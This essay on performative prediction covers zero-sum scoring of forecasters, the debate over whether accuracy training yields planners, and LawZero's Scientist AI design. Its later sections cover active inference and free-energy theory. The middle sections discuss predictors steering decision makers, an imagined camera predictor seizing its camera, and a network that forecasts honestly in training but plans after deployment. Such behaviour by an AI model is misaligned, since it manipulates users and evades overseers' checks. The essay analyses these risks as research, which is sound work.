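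Requiring calibration of this kind can lead to the least informative forecasts available. In Perdomo's example, announcing $x$ makes the true chance $x+0.01$ if $x$ is at most 50%, and $x-0.01$ otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a figure just above it is calibrated on average, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in that world. Announcing 0% or 100% would reduce that error to 0.01.

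### Making forecasters compete

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the better prospects. This removes the original problem, because each forecast already takes the hospital's reaction as given, but the forecaster can now influence which treatment the hospital chooses. If she honestly announces 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital gives the extra care and her expected squared error is 0.16. If she falsely announces 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it and her expected squared error is only 0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster removes this incentive to lie, provided that the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

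Hudson's remedy is to hire at least two forecasters and score each on how much she beats the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's error minus her own, so the scores always add up to zero. For each treatment, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts.

If both forecasters are honest, each expects a score of 0 whichever treatment the hospital picks, because an easier question helps her rival as much as it helps her. Suppose one of them instead announces 95% with care. The hospital still sees the rival's 20% and gives the care. The liar's expected error is 0.7225 against the rival's 0.16, so she loses 0.5625. If both tell this lie, the hospital withholds care and both score 0, but then either could gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth. An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only her own forecasts. Hudson proves that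 in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the treatment it would choose if it knew the true chances, and that only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the incentive.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a setting designed to reward steering the decision maker. Models trained alone became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed steering from models that had already learned it.

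The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true chances, which real forecasters never do. However, versions of the simulation in which the two forecasts differed still worked. Honesty about treatments the hospital doesn't choose is only weakly rewarded, because no outcome exists to check those forecasts against. A forecaster who announces 99% instead of 90% for an unused treatment is not penalised, unless the hospital sometimes chooses treatments at random.

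A larger limitation is that somebody has to list the decisions through which a forecast could affect the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, which leaves the forecaster free to influence the choice of dish. A hospital choosing between two treatments can draw up a complete list, but the newspaper can't do so for a bank run, because thousands of depositors each make their own decision after reading the forecast.

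Where the method applies, it works by changing the forecaster's utility function. Each competitor still maximises an expected score and may understand exactly how the hospital will react, but she can no longer raise her score by making the patients' outcomes more predictable.

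## Whether training for accuracy produces a planner

A forecaster who leaves the cloud-seeding lever alone and one who pulls it can both have accuracy as their goal. Training a network to be accurate might produce either kind of forecaster. Some writers on AI safety expect any sufficiently capable predictor to start using its influence on the world to lower its error, even if nobody trained it to. Others think ordinary training works against this.

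### From general ability to planning

The argument for expecting a planner has three premises:

1. Predicting difficult things takes general abilities, such as choosing which evidence to examine and which line of thought to pursue. Training produces these abilities only because they lower error, so the system already uses them to lower error.
2. A predictor with enough general ability will work out that people act on its forecasts, and that events around its own computer affect its results.
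3. When a system that uses its abilities to lower error finds a new way of lowering it, it will use that too.

So a capable predictor will eventually choose forecasts for their effects, or interfere with whatever it is predicting. For example, a system that predicts the images from a camera could reach perfect accuracy by seizing the camera and making it show a blank picture forever. In an online debate, one proponent of the argument conceded that the last premise isn't logically necessary, since a system could understand its influence and never use it, but thought that such a system would naturally generalise to using it.

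### What past data can penalise

Critics usually reject the last premise. They also reject part of the first, because they think training builds the ability to answer the current question, not to lower error by any means. Neither side disputes that a capable predictor could understand its own influence.

Developers normally train predictors on records of past events. A network trained on old weather records can't gain by making one day's forecast worse so that the next day is easier to predict, because the records already contain the next day's weather. The worse forecast only raises the network's error, so training weakens whatever produced it.

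One defender of this reply went too far in adding that nobody would train a predictor on the error it gets after changing the world, since doing so is hard and the results would be unwelcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data that those models bring about, and some of the algorithms try to anticipate the change.

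The counterargument is that a system may behave well only until people start using it. Suppose a network is trained on weather records that end in December 2025. It forecasts honestly for every date up to then, but from January 2026 it chooses forecasts that will make later ones easier to get right. Its training error is the same as that of a network that always forecasts honestly, so training on those records can't distinguish between them.

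The records are equally compatible with a network that outputs 0% every day from January 2026, or one that crashes that month. Proponents of the rejoinder therefore need a reason to expect the planner in particular. They return to the first premise, arguing that a general habit of lowering error applies to old and new situations alike, while a crash in January would be an arbitrary addition.

Critics answer that training would penalise a planner before it became competent. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and an early, clumsy planner would sometimes mistake a training day for a real one. If it announced a 60% chance of rain instead of the correct 70% on one training day in a hundred, its average squared error would rise by 0.0001. That increase is tiny, but nothing offsets it. The planning would survive only if the network also learned to hide it, and learning neither is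 simpler. Proponents reply that a weak system has no plans to penalise, because it can't yet do anything except forecast.

Both sides can accept that many different networks fit the same records. They disagree about which of these networks training is likely to find.

### Preparing for later words

Training on fixed data does reward a language model for using computation to predict later tokens that it could have used to predict the next one. The model processes text one token at a time, and its calculations at each token remain available when it predicts later ones. Because training lowers the total error over all tokens, it can strengthen a calculation that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict one much later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation for why earlier calculations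 help with later tokens, "breadcrumbs", is that the calculations most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later.

To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", preventing errors on later tokens from adjusting earlier calculations. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary models had an error of 0.0074, while myopic models had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, but it became noticeable in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

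So training doesn't penalise every trade of accuracy now for accuracy later. But the later token is already in the text, so preparing for it can only make the network better at predicting that token. Someone who pulls the cloud-seeding lever changes tomorrow's weather to make it easier to predict.

Language models also plan the text they write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for such planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must shape the preceding words so that the later word fits. Being able to read the later word off the model's internal activity isn't enough, because an observer could do that with a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan.

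Researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found in 2025 that a representation of "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Altering that representation changed both.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed to write it.

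Poems gave weaker results. Given 985 opening lines, the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time but seldom shaped the second line around it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence that planning is more general, finding it in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Such findings depend on how strict the test is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a rhyme as causally active only if swapping in the model's internal state from a poem with a different rhyme redirects the output towards the new rhyme.

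Planning which words will come later is part of predicting text well. People write "an" because they are about to write "accountant", and poets with a rhyme in mind choose words that lead to it, so a model that predicts people well has to plan ahead in the same way. Its plans concern the text, just as a chess program's plan to sacrifice a queen concerns the board.

A model that planned to make prediction easier would write differently from one that only followed its forecasts. Suppose a poem continues with ordinary verse 90% of the time and 10% of the time with a refrain that repeats a single word, which is much easier to predict. A model that follows its forecasts will write the refrain one time in ten, whereas a model that minimises future error would write it every time. Training on existing poems discourages this, because giving the refrain a 90% chance instead of 10% would raise the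 expected logarithmic error on that choice from 0.325 to 2.08. The rhyme studies show models writing towards a word that suits the poem, but they didn't test whether a model would give a worse forecast to make the rest of the poem more predictable.

### Algorithms that shift their own data

The most direct experiments on that kind of sacrifice used very small systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built tasks in which a learning algorithm could improve its results either by doing the task or by changing its own future data.

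In one task, the algorithm predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so predicting zero for both minimised the expected squared error in the current round. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other exactly zero in the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error but removed all uncertainty about the other number in the next. With ordinary gradient descent, the algorithm did not make this trade and predicted close to zero.

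The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. A copy that had been making the distorted prediction faced an easier question, scored well and was duplicated. This happened more often with large populations and frequent replacement. The only change was the selection among copies, since the measure of error and the training of each copy stayed the same.

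Another task adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that each agent played against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. An algorithm that maximises only the current reward should therefore defect. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

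The algorithm hadn't looked ahead. Because it tended to repeat its moves, most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and received a reward of 0, while many of its defections followed defection and received −0.5. It credited the current move with a benefit that the previous move had caused. A system can therefore steer its own future without planning, so steering alone doesn't prove that training has produced a planner.

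Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted which articles users would click. The articles users saw increased their interest in those topics and affected whether they stayed. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy but changed the users faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

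The remedy was to move the copies between parallel environments, so that when one copy made the next question easier, a competing copy benefited. This nearly removed the problem in the small tasks, although cooperation remained as high as 20% in some settings. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

These results limit the reply about fixed data. A system may learn nothing from its influence during training and still be kept because of that influence, if people select among systems by their results in use. In a later simulation by Hudson (2025), predictors learned to steer a decision maker towards predictable actions, but the training was designed to reward steering. There seems to be no published test of whether a large language model trained only on fixed text will sacrifice accuracy to make later events more predictable.

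### A disinterested predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to exclude such selection from the whole training process. Their predictor is part of Scientist AI, a design that the research organisation LawZero is developing. The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true.

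The training data separates measurements and proofs from records of what people have said. A statement such as "The Earth is flat" is recorded only as something a certain source wrote, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues intend this to stop the predictor from imitating the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating a starting distribution $P_0$ on a fixed dataset $D_n$:

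$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n).$$

The training objective is zero when the predictor's answers equal $P_n$ and positive otherwise. It works like the utility function $-(x-p)^2$ of the forecaster who left the lever alone, because making a question easier doesn't bring an answer closer to the target.

Training also must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of its answers. For instance, developers couldn't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and forecasts the team's results. The player could forecast a defeat and then play badly to make it come true. If training never uses the result of the match, it can't reward this.

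The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest asking it how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and repeating this for many different answers, though they regard answering such questions accurately as an open problem. For the petrol forecast, the predictor would give the chance of a shortage under each possible announcement. Separate software, called the scaffold, would then look for an answer that remains correct once announced. If there are several, as with the bank run, the scaffold would choose between them using rules that people have written and can inspect. It might choose 10% over 90% because a run would be harmful. This design puts the preference between futures in the scaffold rather than the predictor.

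Bengio and colleagues also define this neutrality mathematically, as consequence-invariance. An invariant predictor gives a statement the same probability as its rearranged version, under any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. The posterior $P_n$ has this property. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly lack it because its errors are lopsided, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process.

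In their example, a number rises or falls by one at each step, and the predicted chance of a rise becomes the true chance if it is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could push the number towards +10 by predicting 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. But rises and falls are symmetric, so an invariant predictor that predicts 75% at +3 must predict 25% at −3. The steering rule predicts 75% at both, so an invariant predictor cannot follow it.

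Bengio and colleagues point out that a rule pushing the number towards 0 would pass this mirror test. Announcing 75% at every positive number and 25% at every negative one would also pass, and it lowers the expected squared error of a step from 0.25 to 0.1875 by making the path more predictable. Other rearrangements might exclude these rules. The protection a real system would get depends on how many usable symmetries its world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

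### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the target exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also consider the imperfect predictors it might produce. Their safety theorem, Theorem 5.26, concerns a harm that the designers name in advance. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the odds of this harm by too much. A predictor is "dangerous" if using it with the guardrail still raises the odds of harm beyond a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

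$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into bands with similar training error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If the share is never above one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because every probability is at most 1.

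The proof only averages over the bands. It assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" given this assumption. The bound is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't concentrate on them, but neither their rarity nor the degree of concentration can be calculated in practice.

They argue that harmful predictors would be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

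A planner's mistakes wouldn't be independent, because one goal could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the mistakes, the harmful patterns are a tiny fraction of all the patterns with the same total error. But harmful patterns could be rare among all patterns and still common among networks, because a short rule, such as "forecast honestly until January 2026, then plan", can determine an unlimited number of answers. The argument for expecting planners is that general ability tends to bring planning with it. If that is right, planners could be common among networks with low error. The theorem therefore assumes an answer to the older dispute instead of settling it. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the assumption by searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove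 it.

The theorem also concerns harm rather than planning in general, so a predictor that harmlessly steered the weather towards dry days wouldn't count as dangerous. The theorem doesn't show that the ideal posterior is safe, which requires the further assumption that $P_n$ recognises the relevant hazards well enough for its guardrail to work. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in words, a problem their design only partly addresses.

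Critics of an earlier version of Scientist AI thought it drew too sharp a line between predictors and agents. A program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its highest-graded move. A defender answered that an agent's outputs depend on how people will respond to them, while a predictor's depend only on what is true. The difference is real but can be hard to detect from outside. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained on logarithmic error has no goal, but one that gives double weight to errors on one class has a preference. By that standard, Dina has a preference because she counts errors on rainy days four times as heavily, and Eli has none, even though the two make the same forecasts whatever evidence arrives.

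Consequence-invariance also applies to only one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add what happened after deployment to the next run's dataset, as ordinary observations. They forbid selecting a predictor for its effects, but a company might drop a whole design because its forecasts sold badly or turned out wrong, and keep one whose forecasts made the world easier to predict. Population-based training selected among copies of a model in the same way, and the copies that survived were the ones that had changed their own data.

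## Systems that act to reduce their own prediction error

A system can reduce its prediction error by changing its predictions or by changing the world to match them. For example, a forecaster who has predicted rain could reduce her error by seeding the clouds. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued since the mid-2000s that living things reduce error in both ways, with perception changing an animal's beliefs to fit the world and action changing the world to fit the animal's predictions. Friston calls the general claim the free energy principle, and its account of action is called active inference.

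*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes how the theory grew from an account of the cortex's response to the senses into a general theory of behaviour. The theory is meant to explain homeostasis, the ability to keep variables such as blood sugar within a preferred range. Keeping blood sugar steady may involve learning to hunt, trade or buy food, so an explanation of homeostasis could also explain a lot of behaviour.

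### Free energy in perception

Let $q$ be a system's belief about something hidden, such as tomorrow's weather, and let $x$ be what it observes, such as a barometer reading. The variational free energy of the belief is

$$F(q,x)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)-\ln p(x).$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the exact posterior from Bayes' rule, $p(\cdot\mid x)$. The second is the surprisal of the observation, the logarithmic error of the system's earlier forecast of $x$.

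Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance, and the barometer reads low before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. She gave a low reading a 50% chance, so seeing one gives her a surprise of 0.693. If she leaves her belief in rain at 50%, her free energy is 0.916. If she raises it to 80%, the value given by Bayes' rule, her free energy falls to 0.693. No change in belief can lower it further, because the reading has already happened. Only an action that leads to less surprising readings in future could bring her free energy below that level.

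Applying Bayes' rule exactly requires a sum over every possible hidden state, and there may be far too many states to calculate it. Rearranging the free energy avoids this sum, so a system can search a limited family of simple beliefs for the one with the lowest free energy. Levine presents this as a natural model of a reasoner with limited computing power.

### The dark room

If animals act to avoid surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Their expected surprise in the room would be zero, whereas on a street where the next vehicle is equally likely to be a car or a bicycle, even a perfect forecaster has an expected surprise of 0.693 nats. Animals rarely live in dark, silent rooms, so the theory that they act to avoid surprise seems to be false.

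Some defenders reply that the theory concerns average error over a long time. They argue that anyone who stays in the dark room will get hungry, and that creatures like us don't expect to be hungry for long. But most animals are hungry every day, and a starving animal with a good memory would forecast its hunger accurately, so the reply works only if "expect" means something other than "forecast".

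The standard answer replaces the system's forecast with a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations the system tries to bring about. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. If the distribution gives 99% to being warm and 1% to being cold, then a cold, dark room produces a surprise of 4.605, however well the creature predicts the cold. Putting on a coat reduces the surprise to 0.010. The theory also allows for creatures whose goal distribution favours darkness, and they would still stay in the room.

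### A prediction that never changes

Levine sums up this idea by calling a goal "a prediction the agent works to make true". Whether a goal really is a prediction depends on what happens when it turns out wrong. If a room stays at 15°C for a month, anyone who had forecast 20°C would lower the forecast, but a thermostat set to 20°C would keep its setting and continue signalling for heat. Engineers call such a number a set point, and in a person we would call it an intention.

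People can also hold a forecast and an intention that conflict. Someone may want a colleague to go out with him and fully expect her to refuse. If he had only one distribution for both forecast and intention, and acted to make it accurate, he would behave in a way that made her refusal more certain. Instead he asks as charmingly as he can, because he wants her to accept.

A less clear case comes from one account of movement, in which a person reaches for a cup because the brain predicts the feeling of a hand on the cup and temporarily discounts the evidence that the hand is still on the keyboard. The arm then moves until the prediction is true. During the movement, the prediction works like an intention, although the brain can drop it a second later.

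*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) proposes, for a related reason, keeping a model of what is likely to happen separate from a model of what the agent wants to happen. An agent with only the second model would misjudge its surroundings and so be bad at getting what it wanted.

A distribution that the system never revises in light of evidence is therefore better described as an intention. "Prediction error" relative to that distribution is distance from a goal, and a system that acts to reduce this distance several steps ahead is planning, unlike the forecaster who ignored the cloud-seeding lever.

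### From a goal distribution to a utility function

Active inference scores each policy $\pi$ by its expected free energy. In Levine's version, this is

$$G(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[-\ln g(x_t)\bigr]\;-\;\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t),$$

and lower scores are better. Here $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world. The first term is the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the goal distribution. The second is the information that each observation should give about the hidden state:

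$$I_\pi(z_t;x_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q_\pi(z_t\mid x_t)\,\|\,Q_\pi(z_t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $Q_\pi(z_t)$ is what the system expects to believe before the observation and $Q_\pi(z_t\mid x_t)$ is what it would believe afterwards.

The first term is easy to translate into decision theory. If the utility of a history is

$$u=\sum_t \ln g(x_t),$$

then minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility. The creature with the coat gets a utility of −0.010 for being warm and −4.605 for being cold.

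The translation also works in reverse, by making the probability of each observation proportional to $e^{u}$. For the walker in the umbrella example, this gives a goal distribution of about 0.005% for getting wet, 0.67% for carrying an umbrella and 99.33% for staying dry without one. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun show that only a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability meets three requirements for rewards. Rewards must be real numbers, more probable events must have higher rewards, and the reward for two events together, such as having coffee and a croissant, must be the reward for the first plus the reward for the second given the first.

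The claim that an animal reduces its error relative to some goal distribution rules out very little on its own, because a goal distribution can encode any bounded utility function over observations, including one that assigns high utility to freezing to death. We have to know the animal's goal distribution to predict what it will do, just as we would have to know its utility function.

The formula does impose one restriction, that utility depends only on what the system observes. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat can read its set temperature while the room gets colder. An active-inference system with the same goal would itself have a reason to hold a candle under the sensor, if that were easier than heating the room.

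### A preference for coin tosses

The information term has no counterpart in ordinary expected utility. An example shows its effect. The forecaster has two levers, one that makes it rain tomorrow and one that keeps tomorrow dry. She can choose a lever herself or let a machine choose by tossing a fair coin out of her sight. In each case, she sees the weather through her window the next day. Her goal distribution assigns a probability of 50% each to rain and a dry day.

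| Choice | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain lever | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Dry lever | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

If she pulls either lever, looking out of the window tells her nothing new. If she leaves the choice to the coin, looking gives her 0.693 nats of information, the amount in one fair coin toss. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. She is therefore indifferent between the levers but strictly prefers the coin toss to both.

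The coin toss selects each lever with equal probability, so any utility function over the weather and what she sees must give it the average of the two levers' utilities. If the levers have equal utility, the coin toss must have the same utility. Her preference therefore breaks the independence axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and no utility function over these outcomes fits it. The petrol forecaster broke the axiom in a similar way when she preferred a coin toss between two chances of a shortage to either chance alone.

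The violation doesn't depend on the tie. When an observation fully reveals the hidden state, as the window does here, the expected free energy for one day simplifies to

$$G=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{g(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that she will see $x$. This is the divergence between what she predicts and her goal distribution, and it is lowest when the two are equal. If her goal distribution gives rain 70%, certain rain scores 0.357, an even coin toss scores 0.087, and a lottery with a 70% chance of rain scores 0. She likes the last option best, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with $u=\ln g$ would choose certain rain. Gottwald and Braun point out the same tendency to match the desired distribution rather than produce the single most desired outcome.

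Rescaling the utility function can also change her choices, which never happens under expected utility. Multiplying her utilities by ten raises the 70% for rain to 99.98%. Certain rain then scores 0.0002 and the even coin toss scores 3.54. Her preference between them reverses because the difference in utility between rain and a dry day is now ten times as large, while the information in the toss is still 0.693 nats.

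If the scale keeps growing, the information term eventually matters only for breaking ties. A forecaster who is exactly indifferent between rain and a dry day would still prefer the coin toss, because rescaling preserves the tie. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, in this limit, the standard method maximises expected reward only one step ahead, while a recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. The theorem applies to systems that know how their actions change the world and infer hidden states exactly.

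### Counting beliefs as part of the outcome

Including the forecaster's beliefs in the outcomes makes her preferences consistent. Let an outcome consist of the weather, what she sees, and what she believed before and after looking. Its utility is

$$u=\ln g(x)+\mathrm{KL}(\text{belief after}\,\|\,\text{belief before}).$$

The rain lever now leads to "rain that she knew was coming", while the coin toss can lead to "rain that she gave a 50% chance". These are different outcomes, so the coin toss is no longer a mixture of the two levers. In a true mixture, she would learn the result of the toss before looking out of the window. Looking would then give her no information, and she would rank the mixture equal to the levers, as independence requires.

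A forecaster who can only observe needs the same redescription. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and she has one gauge that is always right about which it will be and another that always shows the opposite. If she knows which gauge she is reading, she can predict the weather with certainty from either. If she gets one at random without a label, her probability of rain stays at 50% whatever it shows. As a lottery over weather and readings, the unlabelled gauge is an even mixture of the two labelled ones, but it is much worse for her than either.

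*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) makes this repair precise for one class of problems. A rho-POMDP is a decision problem with hidden states in which an agent's beliefs can earn reward. The result covers agents that run any number of tests, which leave the hidden state unchanged, and then commit to a final choice. For these agents, minimising expected free energy leads to the same choices as maximising ordinary reward plus expected information gain, with one nat of information counting as one unit of reward. The paper extends the result to agents that move between tests, provided that neither moving nor testing changes the hidden facts.

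One test problem has a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the safe door 85% of the time. The expected reward is −45 points for opening a door at once and −7.5 for listening once and then opening the likelier door. A planner that maximises only expected points will therefore listen too. When it had several chances to listen, it chose correctly in 99.5% of trials, the same as the active-inference agent.

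The information term helped when agents had to choose among several tests and couldn't look far ahead. In a game with four options, one worth 10 points and the rest worth 1, the active-inference agent found the best option 87.3% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a reward-only planner that looked equally far ahead. It also averaged more points, 6.27 against 5.65. But when the agents had to find faults in eight components, the information term raised accuracy from 73.0% to 87.9% while lowering the average score from −17.85 to −20.60, because the agent used more points to improve its diagnoses than the improvement earned.

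Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that needs less computation. That fits these results, since a planner with unlimited foresight would already run every worthwhile test. The derivation fixes the weight on information at 1, but only after someone has chosen the scale of the rewards. Cooper and Velasquez emphasise that nobody has to tune this weight, yet their agents used each game's points directly as rewards. Doubling every score would halve the relative weight of information without changing a reward-only planner's choices.

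When tests don't change the hidden state, the total information the agent can expect to gain is limited. With two equally likely doors, the agent starts with 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and its total expected gain from listening can't exceed this, however often it listens. The forecaster with the coin-tossing machine has no such limit, because she can create a new uncertainty every evening and resolve it the next day. She gains 4.85 nats a week from learning how coins landed.

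Her levers change the hidden state, so the equivalence Cooper and Velasquez proved doesn't cover her. They list real cases with the same difficulty, including biopsies, destructive testing of materials and the pursuit of moving prey. In these cases, an agent's belief after a test depends on how the test changed what it measured, and the simple formula for information gain leaves this out.

A utility function over beliefs and weather can still represent the forecaster's preferences, as the formula at the start of this discussion does, but its outcomes now include the odds she faced before she looked. If outcomes can include the lottery itself, a utility function can fit almost any ranking of lotteries, much as a function over whole histories can fit any behaviour. The forecaster's utility function is informative only because it specifies in advance how much each change of belief is worth.

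### Likely events and costly ones

Other critics object to treating goals as expectations. Ransom and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes it hard to explain why people act on unlikely but dangerous possibilities. Rustling grass usually means wind, so a brain that settled on the most likely explanation would ignore it, but it is sometimes safer to assume there is a lion. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw had earlier raised a similar worry about merging probability with utility.

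*The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) uses cancer screening to develop the objection. Most people who have a routine test don't have cancer, but doctors accept many false alarms because missing a cancer can be fatal. Researchers often make the opposite trade-off, accepting a 5% risk of a false discovery but a 20% risk of missing a real one. These choices also depend on how bad each mistake would be, so probabilities alone can't explain them.

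According to Hemmatian and colleagues, Friston argued in 2010 that value is the complement of surprise, and that natural selection has made animals expect the states that are good for them. On this view, a patient with a bad prognosis still "expects", in an evolved sense, to be healthy. Hemmatian and colleagues see two problems with this reply. First, a student who thinks he will probably fail an exam may still study for it, so he can desire a result he doesn't expect. Second, if "expectation" can mean whatever an organism evolved to seek, the theory becomes very hard to test.

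The objection is much weaker against expected free energy with a separate goal distribution. Suppose an animal hears rustling and believes there is a 5% chance that it is a lion. Running away has a utility of −1. Staying has a utility of −100 if there is a lion and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is −5. Staying might also reveal whether there was a lion, but that information is worth at most 0.2 nats. The animal therefore runs, although it believes that the noise was probably the wind.

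Hemmatian and colleagues explicitly exempt models with an independent preference distribution from their criticism. But such models reach the right answer by separating how likely an event is from how bad it would be, as expected-utility theory does, and they no longer explain goals in terms of prediction.

Combining the two distributions is not straightforward either. Gottwald and Braun consider a simple method that draws a goal at random from the desired distribution and then infers which action would lead to it. If someone's desired distribution gives 60% to a beach and 40% to a park, under this method he would set out for the beach 60% of the time, even if the road there were closed. Active inference avoids this by combining the desired distribution with a model of what is achievable. Gottwald and Braun found two main ways of doing so in the literature, which can lead to different behaviour,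 and argue that neither follows from first principles.

### Whether expected free energy follows from free energy

Friston and others have argued that a system which minimises free energy now must also choose actions that minimise it in future. Since the system doesn't have its future observations, it has to minimise an expectation over them. Millidge and colleagues accept the general idea but deny that it leads to the quantity called expected free energy.

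They extend variational free energy to a future time by keeping its form and averaging over the observations the system predicts. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is

$$\mathrm{FEF}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\ln Q(z\mid x)-\ln \tilde p(x,z)\bigr],$$

where $\tilde p$ is a model of the world altered to include the goals. Expected free energy has $\ln Q_\pi(z)$ in place of $\ln Q(z\mid x)$, so it compares the altered model with what the system believes before the observation instead of after it. Millidge and colleagues show that this change is the same as subtracting the expected information gain:

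$$G=\mathrm{FEF}-I.$$

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" concludes that the drive to explore doesn't come from minimising free energy, because the definition of expected free energy, $G$, adds it. The paper also splits the free energy of the future (FEF) into a term for accuracy and a penalty for information gained, and argues that a system minimising the FEF would explore as little as possible.

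If the system's inference is exact, their equations make FEF equal to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\ln g(x)]$, the first term of expected free energy. A system that minimised FEF would then maximise expected utility and satisfy the independence axiom. It would be indifferent between the two levers and the coin toss, which all score 0.693. It would still listen for the tiger, because listening leads to better observations later. So the extension that Millidge and colleagues consider most natural gives a consistent utility function over observations, and the preference for coin tosses comes entirely from the term subtracted in expected free energy.

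One proposed replacement for expected free energy is to minimise the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. It keeps the information term and has a simple interpretation. But for the forecaster with the levers, it gives the same scores as expected free energy, 0.693 for each lever and 0 for the coin toss, so it also violates the independence axiom.

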